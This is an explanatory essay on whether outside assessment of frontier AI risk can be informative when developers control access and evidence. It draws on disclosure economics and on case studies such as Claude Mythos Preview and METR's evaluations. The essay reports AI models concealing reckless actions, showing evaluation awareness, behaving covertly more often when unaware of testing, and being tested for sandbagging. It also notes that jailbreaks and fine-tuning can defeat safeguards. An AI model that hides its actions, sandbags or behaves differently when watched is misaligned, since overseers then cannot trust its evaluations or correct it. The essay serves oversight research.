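# Can outside assessment of frontier AI risk be meaningful when developers control the information?

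## Who assesses frontier AI developers and what information they depend on

In outside assessment of frontier AI, people who do not work for an AI company judge how dangerous its most capable models are and how well the company keeps them under control. Government institutes, nonprofits, specialist firms and university researchers all do some of this work. The closest comparison is financial auditing, but an auditor can usually demand to see a company's accounts, while an AI assessor mostly sees what the company has agreed to show.

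A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sets the cut-off at one year behind the best current performance, so models leave the category as they age. Developers are the companies that train these models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith et al., 2023) describes the governance of these models as in part an information problem. Users and legislators cannot respond sensibly to a risk without a reliable account of it, but there is an information asymmetry, because the developer knows the most and has a product to sell. A developer may misrepresent what it knows, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years. It may also be unaware of a risk, because a large model can do more things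 than any one team can search for, and because a company may prefer not to look too hard. An assessor needs the developer's records to counter concealment, and the freedom to try tests that nobody inside the company thought of to find risks the developer doesn't know about.

### What an assessor judges

Developers have written down much of what there is to assess in safety frameworks, their published rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI now have their own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, describes the usual procedure in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The developer tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial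 help to someone building a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests whether they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic has published them since February 2026. Its reports cover all its models and safeguards together, while a system card, which accompanies a major release, covers one new model and how it changes the overall assessment. GovAI welcomed the reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

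An assessor may therefore have to judge a model's capabilities, the strength of its safeguards, or the developer's argument that the two together leave an acceptable risk. The system card that Anthropic issued in April 2026 for a model named Claude Mythos Preview shows how much a conclusion about risk can depend on that argument. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model passed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. It applied filters and access controls anyway, and concluded that the catastrophic risk was "very low but not negligible". An outsider who measured the model's knowledge of biology would have examined one premise of that conclusion without testing the filters. Anthropic also wrote that the model had outgrown many of the company's most objective tests. It said it was therefore relying on noisy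 trends and on the impressions of its own staff, and outsiders cannot reproduce those impressions.

### New tests, checked tests and reviewed arguments

An evaluation is a test run on a model, while an assessment is an overall judgement of risk that draws on evaluations, documents and interviews. Assessors use these terms for three rather different jobs.

One job of outside assessors is to run new tests. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the British government's AI Security Institute does this. Its staff ask a model banks of questions and grade the answers automatically, set it multi-step tasks such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, have specialists probe it by hand, and compare people who have the model's help with people who have only internet search. The automated tests take a few days, and the most thorough tests take several weeks.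 OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside groups working on cybersecurity and biology tested early versions of GPT-5 before its launch, both with and without safeguards. Some groups could also read the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Checking the developer's own test is a narrower job. An assessor can repeat the test with the same prompts and scoring, which the Frontier Model Forum considers most useful when a result is surprising or close to a threshold. Repetition reveals coding mistakes and results that change when someone rewords a prompt. An assessor can also review the test's design without running it, for example by asking whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. This kind of review misses errors that appear only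 when the test runs, but it is sometimes the only practical choice. While preparing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI estimated the worst case by training a version to be as dangerous as possible. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat that, so OpenAI shared its methods and results with reviewers over several weeks, adopted some of their recommendations, and published its reasons for declining others.

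Outside assessors can also review a developer's argument, checking each step from the test results to the claim of safety for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. METR, a nonprofit that assesses catastrophic risk from AI, did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first real audits of a frontier developer, though at the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose.

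Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. He finds it odd that people so often conflate the two, since they require different skills. He also suspects that, when the risks become serious, third parties will produce only a small part of the relevant facts and the company will report the rest. If he is right, even an excellent reviewer will mostly be reasoning about facts from the company under review.

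Developers also bring in outsiders just to fill gaps in expertise, such as virology, or to add staff during busy periods of testing. This work can make a model safer, but the developer chooses the questions, so a mention of external experts in a system card does not always indicate outside scrutiny.

### The assessors

The main government institutes that test models are Britain's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They can draw on national security expertise that private bodies lack. The British institute has said that the science is too young for its tests to certify a system as safe.

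Nonprofits and firms that assess frontier AI work largely by agreement with developers. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research specialises in models that scheme or deceive, SecureBio in biology, and the company Irregular in cyberattacks.

Academics study models, publish methods and invent many of the tests that everyone else uses. They mostly work with the same access any customer can get. According to Brundage and colleagues, so did most other evaluators at the end of 2025.

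### What only the developer holds

Assessors most obviously depend on developers for access to unreleased models. Developers use their newest models internally for weeks or months before any release, as Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Some versions are never released, including snapshots saved during training and "helpful-only" variants, which answer any request because they have no safeguards. An assessor who wants to know what a model could do for a determined criminal would often rather test the helpful-only variant than the product.

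Assessors also depend on developers for information about training data and methods. Anthropic publicly describes the training data for Mythos Preview as a proprietary mix of internet text, public and private datasets, and text from other models. Nobody can tell from that description whether the data included the questions in a particular safety test. If it did, the test score would measure memory.

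Developers also hold the results of their internal tests, including unpublished ones. Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or show whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

Records of internal use and incidents may matter more than any test. In the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic described rare cases in which the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and even rarer cases in which earlier versions seemed to hide that they had done so. The Institute for Security and Technology noted in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most worrying behaviour came to light during monitored use by Anthropic's staff, after the review meant to catch it. An outside assessor given the model and two weeks to test it might well have missed this behaviour.

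The last category is security arrangements, which cover who can access the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief would copy), how the company monitors its AI agents, and how it would detect a breach. Developers have a good reason not to disclose these in full, since a complete description would help an attacker. The categories of information differ in sensitivity. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adopts a classification by Homewood and colleagues into structural, procedural, operational and technical information. Documents about who is responsible for what carry little security risk, and much of their content is nearly public already. Weights and training pipelines are far more sensitive because a leak could permanently make a dangerous capability available to anyone.

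### One model from training to release

Mythos Preview is a useful example because Anthropic published an unusual amount about its development. During training, early signs suggested that the model would be very capable. Anthropic had announced nothing at that point and decided for itself whether to continue. Before letting staff use the model widely, the company held its first 24-hour review of whether a model might damage internal systems. Anthropic chose the length of the review, carried it out, and judged the result satisfactory. Internal use began on 24 February 2026.

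Staff then found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic gave the model to outside groups, including government bodies, to test for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. These testers could see the model's behaviour, and Anthropic incorporated their findings into its own overall assessment. It has since handled outside results in a similar way. In the system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic cites METR's testing as consistent with its own view of one risk.

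Anthropic's experts wrote up their findings on Mythos Preview, colleagues commented, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decided how the model changed the existing risk report. The most capable model that report had discussed was Claude Opus 4.6. The public learned of Mythos Preview and could read its system card in April, about six weeks after internal use began. Anthropic released the model only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, and said its safety framework had not required this restriction. The company's account does not describe any outside tester having the power to stop or delay a step in this process.

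On 29 April 2026, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to request outside review of risk reports and to approve the reviewers the company chooses.

### How outside assessment began

OpenAI says it has supported independent testing of unreleased models since it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, examined GPT-4 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 was evaluated for six months in total before its release, and recommended that outside scrutiny of its successors last at least as long.

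By late 2023 fifteen companies had signed voluntary commitments at the White House that called for external red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. Britain set up a £100 million task force, the forerunner of its institute. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers promised to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". That August, the US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on access to models before release.

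Practice lagged behind. In spring 2024, critics in the AI safety community complained that developers were hardly using outside assessors, and that METR, which many people thought had ongoing access, had apparently had none since the first half of 2023. The dated list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* supports them, with no entries between GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and GPT-4o in August 2024. The complaint was slightly overstated, since Google had let outside groups test a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks, though only with black-box access, which let them send inputs and read outputs. Developers also had practical complaints. Anthropic said that working with METR had taken significant scientific and engineering support.

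Access has widened since. METR lists six partnership entries between August 2024 and April 2025, although at least one model, GPT-4o, had already been on sale for months. The larger change came in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each supplied their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They also supplied non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. Some assessors now work inside developers, and new laws and a White House accord have added further duties and promises.

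A developer can withhold access it previously granted, and a government may influence that decision. Britain's institute had seen Anthropic's models at several stages of development, along with internal security information, but in September 2026 Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to press reports collected in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). By 12 October, the US government had reportedly dropped the request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its early access (quoted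 in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, Stan, 2026).

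## When a favourable outside report is evidence of safety

Access to a model does not by itself make an assessment worth having. People who call an outside assessment meaningful may mean any of three things. It may be informative, so that a reasonable reader should change their view of how dangerous the model is. It may support accountability by giving a regulator, a customer or a journalist something definite to hold the developer to. Or it may be effective, so that somebody with power over the model makes a different decision because of it.

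An assessment can have one of these qualities without the others. OpenAI adopted some recommendations from the outsiders who reviewed its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, so that review had an effect, whether or not the public learned much from it. An outsider who shows that a company skipped a test required by its own safety framework holds the company accountable, but may still not know whether the model is dangerous. An informative report changes nothing if its readers lack the power or interest to act on it. But accountability and effect are worth little when the report misleads, because a government that becomes less cautious because of a false finding would have been better off without the report.

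Favourable reports are harder to judge than adverse ones because the company that supplied the evidence wanted a favourable result. An adverse finding usually goes against that company's wishes, which is some reason to believe it.

### The sceptical argument

The case against outside assessment has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A favourable report is evidence of safety only if the assessor would probably have written something different had the risk been high.
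2. The developer chooses what the assessor sees.
3. The developer gains from a favourable report.
4. The developer will therefore choose evidence that leads to a favourable report whether the risk is high or low, and such a report is not evidence of safety.

A favourable report is evidence of safety only if it could have come out differently. Hardly anyone disputes this, since it follows from the rules of probability. Anderljung and colleagues recall, for example, that Volkswagen designed cars to meet emissions standards only while regulators were testing them. Such a car passed however much it polluted on the road, so a pass gave regulators no information about its road emissions.

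There is plenty of evidence that developers have control over outside assessments. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Anderljung and colleagues point out that whoever decides on access can in practice veto the whole assessment.

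Whoever chooses the test can sway an assessor's conclusion without hiding any results. *Bayesian Persuasion*, by Kamenica and Gentzkow, gives the example of a judge who thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and would acquit without an investigation. The prosecutor always wants a conviction and chooses the investigation, but must by law report its full results. Among 100 such defendants, the prosecutor's best choice of investigation points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works, so he sees a 50% chance of guilt in each of those 60 cases and, if ties go to the prosecutor, convicts all 60. A developer can do something similar by choosing a test that safe models always pass and dangerous models often pass, even if it publishes every score.

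A favourable report helps a developer win customers and reassure governments, so the developer has a reason to look for an assessor who will write one. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the economics of product ratings, describes how sellers who shop around for ratings and disclose them selectively can bias the published ratings even if every agency's own estimates are unbiased. Certifiers sometimes help sellers hide failures by keeping the names of failed applicants secret, so a reader who sees only the passes cannot tell how many failures there were. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) gives reasons why certifiers may do this, including sellers' wish to avoid the stigma of rejection.

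However, motive and opportunity do not quite prove the conclusion. It holds only if the developer also knows which evidence would be damaging and keeps nearly all of it from the assessor.

### What missing evidence does to a clean report

An invented example shows how much depends on that "nearly all". Suppose that 20% of frontier models are dangerous in a particular way. An assessor with full evidence still makes mistakes, and gives a clean report to 10% of the dangerous models and 95% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 of the 200 dangerous ones and 760 of the 800 safe ones get a clean report. The chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous is therefore 20 in 780, or about 2.6%.

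If developers withhold the evidence behind 60% of the findings that would have been adverse, the assessor sees nothing wrong with those models and gives them clean reports. Of the 180 dangerous models the assessor would have caught with full evidence, 108 now get clean reports, as do 24 of the 40 safe models that would have set off a false alarm. Clean reports then cover 128 dangerous models and 784 safe ones, so the chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous is about 14%. If developers withhold all such evidence, every model gets a clean report and the chance stays at 20%, the same as before the assessment.

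| Would-be adverse findings whose evidence developers withhold | Dangerous models with a clean report | Safe models with a clean report | Chance of danger after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 200 | 760 of 800 | 2.6% |
| 60% | 128 of 200 | 784 of 800 | 14% |
| All | 200 of 200 | 800 of 800 | 20% |

If the developer withholds a share w of adverse findings, the chance of danger after a clean report is (0.02 + 0.18w) / (0.78 + 0.22w). Withholding even a tenth of them raises this chance from 2.6% to 4.7%.

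This arithmetic holds even when the developer acts in good faith. The evidence might be missing because a security team refused to release it, or because the assessor had two weeks for work that needed eight. If the assessor treats missing evidence as an absence of problems, the clean report loses the same amount of value whatever the reason for the gap. The sceptic can therefore drop the premise about the developer's gains and still have a serious argument that also applies to scrupulous companies.

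Unlike favourable reports, adverse reports stay just as reliable when evidence is withheld, though there are fewer of them. With full evidence, the assessor issues 220 adverse reports, of which 180 are correct, so an adverse report means an 82% chance of danger. With 60% of the evidence withheld, the assessor issues only 88, of which 72 are correct, which is again 82%.

### False assurance

Some critics hold that weak assessment is worse than none. Anderljung and colleagues warn that badly designed scrutiny could create "a false sense of security", and cite Enron, whose auditors failed to report an ongoing fraud. They also attribute the Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly to a certification process rushed to meet Boeing's delivery schedule. In both cases, people relied on an outside check that had failed.

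The critics are right that weak assessment can do net harm, but only if readers overrate the report and that error changes what somebody does. In the invented example, a regulator who allows a release only if the chance of danger is below 10% would allow nothing without assessments. If the regulator knew that 60% of adverse findings went missing, they would put the chance of danger after a clean report at 14% and still allow nothing. If they believed that assessors had seen everything, they would put it at 2.6% and allow the release of 912 models, 128 of them dangerous.

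They are wrong about a more permissive regulator. A regulator who tolerates a 25% chance of danger would allow all 1,000 models if there were no assessments. The weak assessments would stop 88 of them, including 72 dangerous ones, even if the regulator believed every clean report. False assurance is therefore most harmful where people would otherwise have been cautious. Frontier AI is mostly closer to the permissive case, since developers largely decide for themselves what to release. False assurance could still do harm there more slowly, if a run of clean reports convinces legislators that they don't need to demand better evidence.

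Warning readers may not solve the problem. Dranove and Jin cite Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's argument that people discount a biased certifier's advice too little, even when the certifier has disclosed a conflict of interest. A more specific warning might work better. Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels that are meant to give such a warning by making clear what a reader has to assume to trust a particular audit.

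### The case for assessment

Defenders of outside assessment can accept that a favourable report is evidence of safety only if the report could have been unfavourable. They mainly dispute that the developer chooses what the assessor sees. Developers do not fully understand the models they hand over. Anderljung and colleagues note that users discovered many past capabilities only after release, by trying new prompts or connecting models to tools. An assessor who tests a model can likewise produce new evidence, which the developer could not have selected in advance.

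This defence is strong when the developer is unaware of a risk, for example when a specialist in pathogens finds an ability that nobody at the company had thought to look for. It offers little assurance about a danger that the developer has found and decided to hide, or about records that no test of the model could reproduce. Even without knowing what an assessor would find, the developer can limit it by offering a weaker version of the model or only a few days of access. The defence also depends on assessors who look for surprises with what Anderljung and colleagues call a "searching attitude", more like scientists than auditors.

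A defender can also say that the premise about the developer's gains is true but incomplete. Developers would suffer from accidents and thefts too, and their own staff are usually the first to work with a new model. A company that wants to persuade a wary government also has a reason to accept a test it might fail, because passing a test it could not fail would persuade nobody. Developers' conduct provides some evidence of this. Anthropic published unflattering findings about Mythos Preview, and four companies let METR examine their most capable internal models. A sceptic can answer that a company may admit some embarrassing facts to make its silence about others more credible. That is possible, but a sceptic who says so can no longer claim that developers let through only good news.

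Finally, the sceptic's conclusion is too strong even if the premises are true. A clean report that lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 14% is some evidence of safety, though weak, and the programme that produced it also produces credible adverse reports. Without such a programme, outsiders would usually have only the developer's word.

Both sides could agree on the invented example and still disagree about real cases, because they differ on how much of the adverse evidence does not reach assessors. Nobody outside the companies can measure that share directly. Knowing when a developer had withheld something would be the next best thing.

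### Silence as bad news

Suppose readers of the invented reports could see which ones rested on incomplete evidence. When developers withhold 60%, 132 models have such reports, and 108 of those models are dangerous. A reader would put the chance of danger at 82%, the same as after an adverse finding, so the developers would gain nothing by withholding.

Economists know this as the unravelling result. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with boxes of apples. A closed box can hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may withhold it, but cannot lie, because the buyer will eventually open the box. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, the buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there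 is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. A seller who understands this will state the true number.

When there are many sellers, the one with the best product discloses first, to stand out. That lowers the average quality of those who have stayed silent, so the next best now has a reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst is left. Grossman's argument also works for a monopolist, because the pressure comes from buyers' suspicion and doesn't require competition.

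Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for any interested party who supplies evidence to a decision-maker, including a regulated firm that wants to influence its regulator. In his model, a salesman has several pieces of data and can report or conceal each one, but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom noted that the buyer must be able to check both the data and the statement "I have reported everything I know."

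If these conditions held for frontier AI, outsiders would hardly need legal powers, because they could ask for the evidence and treat any refusal as an admission that it was unfavourable. Some developers do disclose voluntarily, and the spread of safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one looks a little like unravelling. But a company can publish a framework without revealing how dangerous its models are. For evidence about the models themselves, most of the conditions hold only partly.

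### Why developers can afford to stay silent

Readers often cannot check the claim. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can confirm, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A released model's score on a public test can be checked like the diamond's weight, but Anthropic's verdict of a "very low but not negligible" risk is closer to the doctor's boast. A buyer can check some claims later by opening the box, but a year without a catastrophe would not settle whether the verdict was right, because that is the most likely outcome whether the annual risk is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. For products whose quality is hard to describe, Grossman suggests that sellers offer a warranty against breakdown instead. A warranty would not work for the largest risks, because no company could pay for the damage.

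Readers may also be unable to tell whether the evidence exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet even when disclosure would not affect the firm's future earnings. One explanation, set out in Jiang's (2025) lecture notes, *Module 4*, is that the manager might have nothing to disclose. Some sellers of apples, for example, may not have counted them. Buyers then cannot assume that every unlabelled box is nearly empty, so sellers who know that theirs are can stay silent and pass for sellers who have not counted. If p is the chance that a seller has not counted, and every number of apples is equally likely, then sellers who have counted stay silent when they have fewer than 100√p / (1 + √p) apples. When a quarter of sellers have not counted, this threshold is about 33 apples. Even if only one seller in a hundred has not counted, it is about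 nine.

This exception matters for AI because outsiders can tell that developers hold some kinds of information but not others. When a company's framework promises a particular test, or its previous system cards all reported one, readers will notice if the result is missing. They have no such guide to incidents during internal use, abandoned experiments or snapshots from the middle of training, so they cannot tell whether a company that reports no incidents had none, did not look for them or did not mention them. In Jiang's version of the model, managers disclose more when the market thinks they are more likely to be informed. This implies that requiring developers only to state which tests they have run would make their silence about the results more revealing. Requiring them to publish every result could lead them to run fewer tests. Dranove and Jin describe models in which sellers who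 must disclose what they find choose to find out less, as when a drug company limits its studies of side effects.

In the same model, firms with better reputations disclose less, because the market interprets their silence more favourably. A developer with a reputation for caution can therefore withhold more than its rivals before readers begin to worry.

Disclosure can also be costly. In a model that Verrecchia published in 1983, which Jiang also explains, a firm discloses only if its news is good enough to cover the cost. If labelling a box costs as much as ten apples are worth, sellers with fewer than 20 apples stay silent. The unlabelled boxes then hold ten apples on average, so a seller with exactly 20 nets the same amount with or without a label. Higher costs lead more sellers to stay silent, and Jiang notes that fiercer competition tends to have the same effect. This exception clearly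 applies to frontier developers. Disclosure can create security risks and reveal training methods to competitors, and preparing evidence takes engineers away from other work. These are good reasons for silence even when a developer has nothing to hide, but a developer with a great deal to hide can cite them too. Telling a few people in confidence has smaller drawbacks than telling everyone, which is the main economic argument for trusted access.

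Even where silence ought to count as bad news, readers may not treat it that way. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, largely because of how they expected receivers to respond, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. AI regulators have expert staff and more at stake than players in an experiment, but people who misjudge a developer's silence about a rare catastrophic risk may go for years without feedback showing that they were wrong.

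Assessors' limited attention gives developers a further advantage. Milgrom finds that when a buyer can absorb only some of the seller's data, the seller will present the most favourable items. A properly sceptical buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item shown. An assessor with two weeks and many documents to read is in a similar position, and would do better to choose the documents than to let the developer choose them.

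Unravelling also assumes, as Dranove and Jin note, that buyers will pay more for any improvement in quality. Customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes in their work, but a pandemic or a major cyberattack would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the developer. The safest company may therefore earn little by proving its safety, and may even lose sales. Cigarette makers were all reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even those with less harmful brands, because the news would have reduced demand for every brand. AI developers may be similarly reluctant to disclose dangers that all their models share.

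Assessors still have to decide how to score a developer's silence, and Buck Shlegeris describes the dilemma this creates. If they score missing evidence with their best guess, any developer that is doing surprisingly badly is better off saying nothing. If they assume the worst, outsiders can't take the scores at face value, and developers can dismiss the assessors as uninformed. AI Lab Watch, a project that rates developers on safety, ran into the second problem when it gave Google a low rating for security because the company had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind then said that they found the ratings less credible. They may well have known of protections that the raters could not see. If so, the rating was a poor estimate of Google's security, even though it was a reasonable response to the lack of disclosure.

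An assessor could avoid the choice by publishing its best estimate with a list of the evidence it requested but did not receive, if the developer permits such a list. Readers could then decide how suspicious to be. But an assessor can only list evidence it knew to ask for, which requires some knowledge of what the developer has.

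## How much access an assessor needs

An assessor's access can range from an ordinary customer's account to working inside the company. The kind of access limits which conclusions about risk a test can support, and what the assessor can already see affects what else it knows to ask for.

The case for deeper access comes mainly from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Casper and colleagues argued that black-box tests miss problems that other methods find, and that a weak audit can create unjustified trust in a system. At the time, the publicly known outside audits of the leading models had been black-box. They feared that this practice would become a rule and that companies would encourage it. Google had already told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct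 access to its source code.

### What each level of access can establish

An assessor with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs. That is enough to test the model with sets of questions, multi-step tasks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. But the assessor can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and often can't tell why the model responded as it did. If a request for help with a pathogen fails, the model may lack the knowledge, it may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test cases can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

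Some assessors can also read the model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example of why this matters. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, by letting the model understand that high scores might block its deployment. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly, so an assessor who saw only the answers would have recorded a pass. But in 52% of the samples, and in none of the comparison samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested. The pass is still evidence against sandbagging, but weaker evidence than it seemed. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, credits such reasoning with much of what researchers know about sandbagging. It leaves open whether the written reasoning is complete,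 since a model can act on something it never writes down.

Fine-tuning access lets an assessor train the model further on examples the assessor chooses. Safety training often hides an ability without removing it, and Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safeguards. An assessor can therefore use fine-tuning to estimate which abilities someone who stole the weights could restore. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because developers spend weeks or months finding good examples and settings, and the assessor may have chosen poor ones.

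White-box access covers the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes an input) and the gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input or the weights would affect the output. An algorithm can use gradients to search for an input that defeats the safeguards, whereas a person would have to guess. The inputs it finds are often strings of gibberish that no human tester would have tried.

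White-box access can also supply some evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an assessor checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the assessor can only collect conversations and find no pandering in them. With access to the model's activations, the assessor can train classifiers to detect whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If every classifier fails, the model probably does not represent the user's politics and so cannot pander to them, though a better classifier might have succeeded. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

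Access to the model itself does not show an assessor how the company uses it. For that, the assessor needs what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access: training data, code, deployment details, internal test results, and staff who can explain them. This access can show whether the company monitors all its internal use, or what its staff did after an alert. It cannot reveal a problem that nobody at the company noticed, and the assessor may have to rely on assurance statements, which are the developer's specific answers to its questions. An assessor can have extensive outside-the-box access without any white-box access.

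### What black-box tests can prove

Defenders of shallow access point out that it can prove a danger exists. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that drew prohibited cybersecurity content from the model across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. The attack worked through conversation, so the experts did not need to see the weights to conclude that the safeguards could fail, and deeper access would not have made the finding more certain.

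*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system, which descriptions of how a company built it cannot provide. *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by mathbabe, who audits algorithms for a living, is blunter. It dismisses the paper by Casper and colleagues as academics writing about work done mostly outside universities. The objection is fair for many systems. For example, an auditor who can send thousands of invented applications to a hiring tool can measure whether it rejects women more often than men without knowing how it works internally.

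Rare and severe failures are harder to detect by testing. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent requests produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when p is greater than about 3/n. A thousand requests without a failure are thus compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day in a model that handles a million requests a day. This calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, but attackers choose theirs to cause failures.

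Tests of ability have the same asymmetry. In one of the British institute's simulated cyberattacks, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI accordingly recommends that assessors describe such a score as a lower bound. A model that fails a task may only have needed a larger budget or better tools.

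### METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026, METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release (METR, 2026). It wanted a quick upper bound on what the model could do, and it had API access, which lets an assessor's software send tasks to a model and receive the output. Tasks provide an upper bound only if the model fails them. If a model fails most tasks that take a skilled person a week, it is unlikely to manage a project that takes a month.

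METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of them about research and development. The model generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. It occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a separate, more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. But METR could not establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities from these results, and wrote that doing so by testing alone would require developing more hard tasks.

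METR nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research and development on frontier projects lasting several weeks. The tests could not settle this, but their results were consistent with the trend in earlier models. METR also relied on that trend and on "a small amount of additional information" from Anthropic, which also supported this conclusion. A trend is a reasonable guide to most new models but a poor guide to one that departs from it, which is the kind an assessor would most want to catch. METR's summary does not describe Anthropic's information, so readers cannot tell how strongly it supports the conclusion.

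This favourable conclusion depended partly on evidence chosen by the company under assessment. METR acknowledged this and said that a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer. The result is best read as a well-informed outsider's provisional opinion, which is useful but does not independently confirm Anthropic's own view.

### Models that recognise a test

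Harder tasks would have helped METR only if the model behaved normally while doing them. A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. It can pick up this ability in training without anyone intending it, unlike the Volkswagen cars that engineers programmed to detect emissions tests. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, put the rate of evaluation awareness at 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in more recent experimental models, in a talk summarised in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025).

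The best evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour comes from an experiment that Apollo Research ran on OpenAI's o3 and describes in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). The researchers edited the model's chain of thought and counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An assessor who ran the first test without editing the reasoning would have recorded little more than half the rate that appeared once reasoning about being tested was removed. Black-box audits of models like o3 therefore no longer faithfully reflect how the models behave in practice, although *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* had counted this as a strength of such audits.

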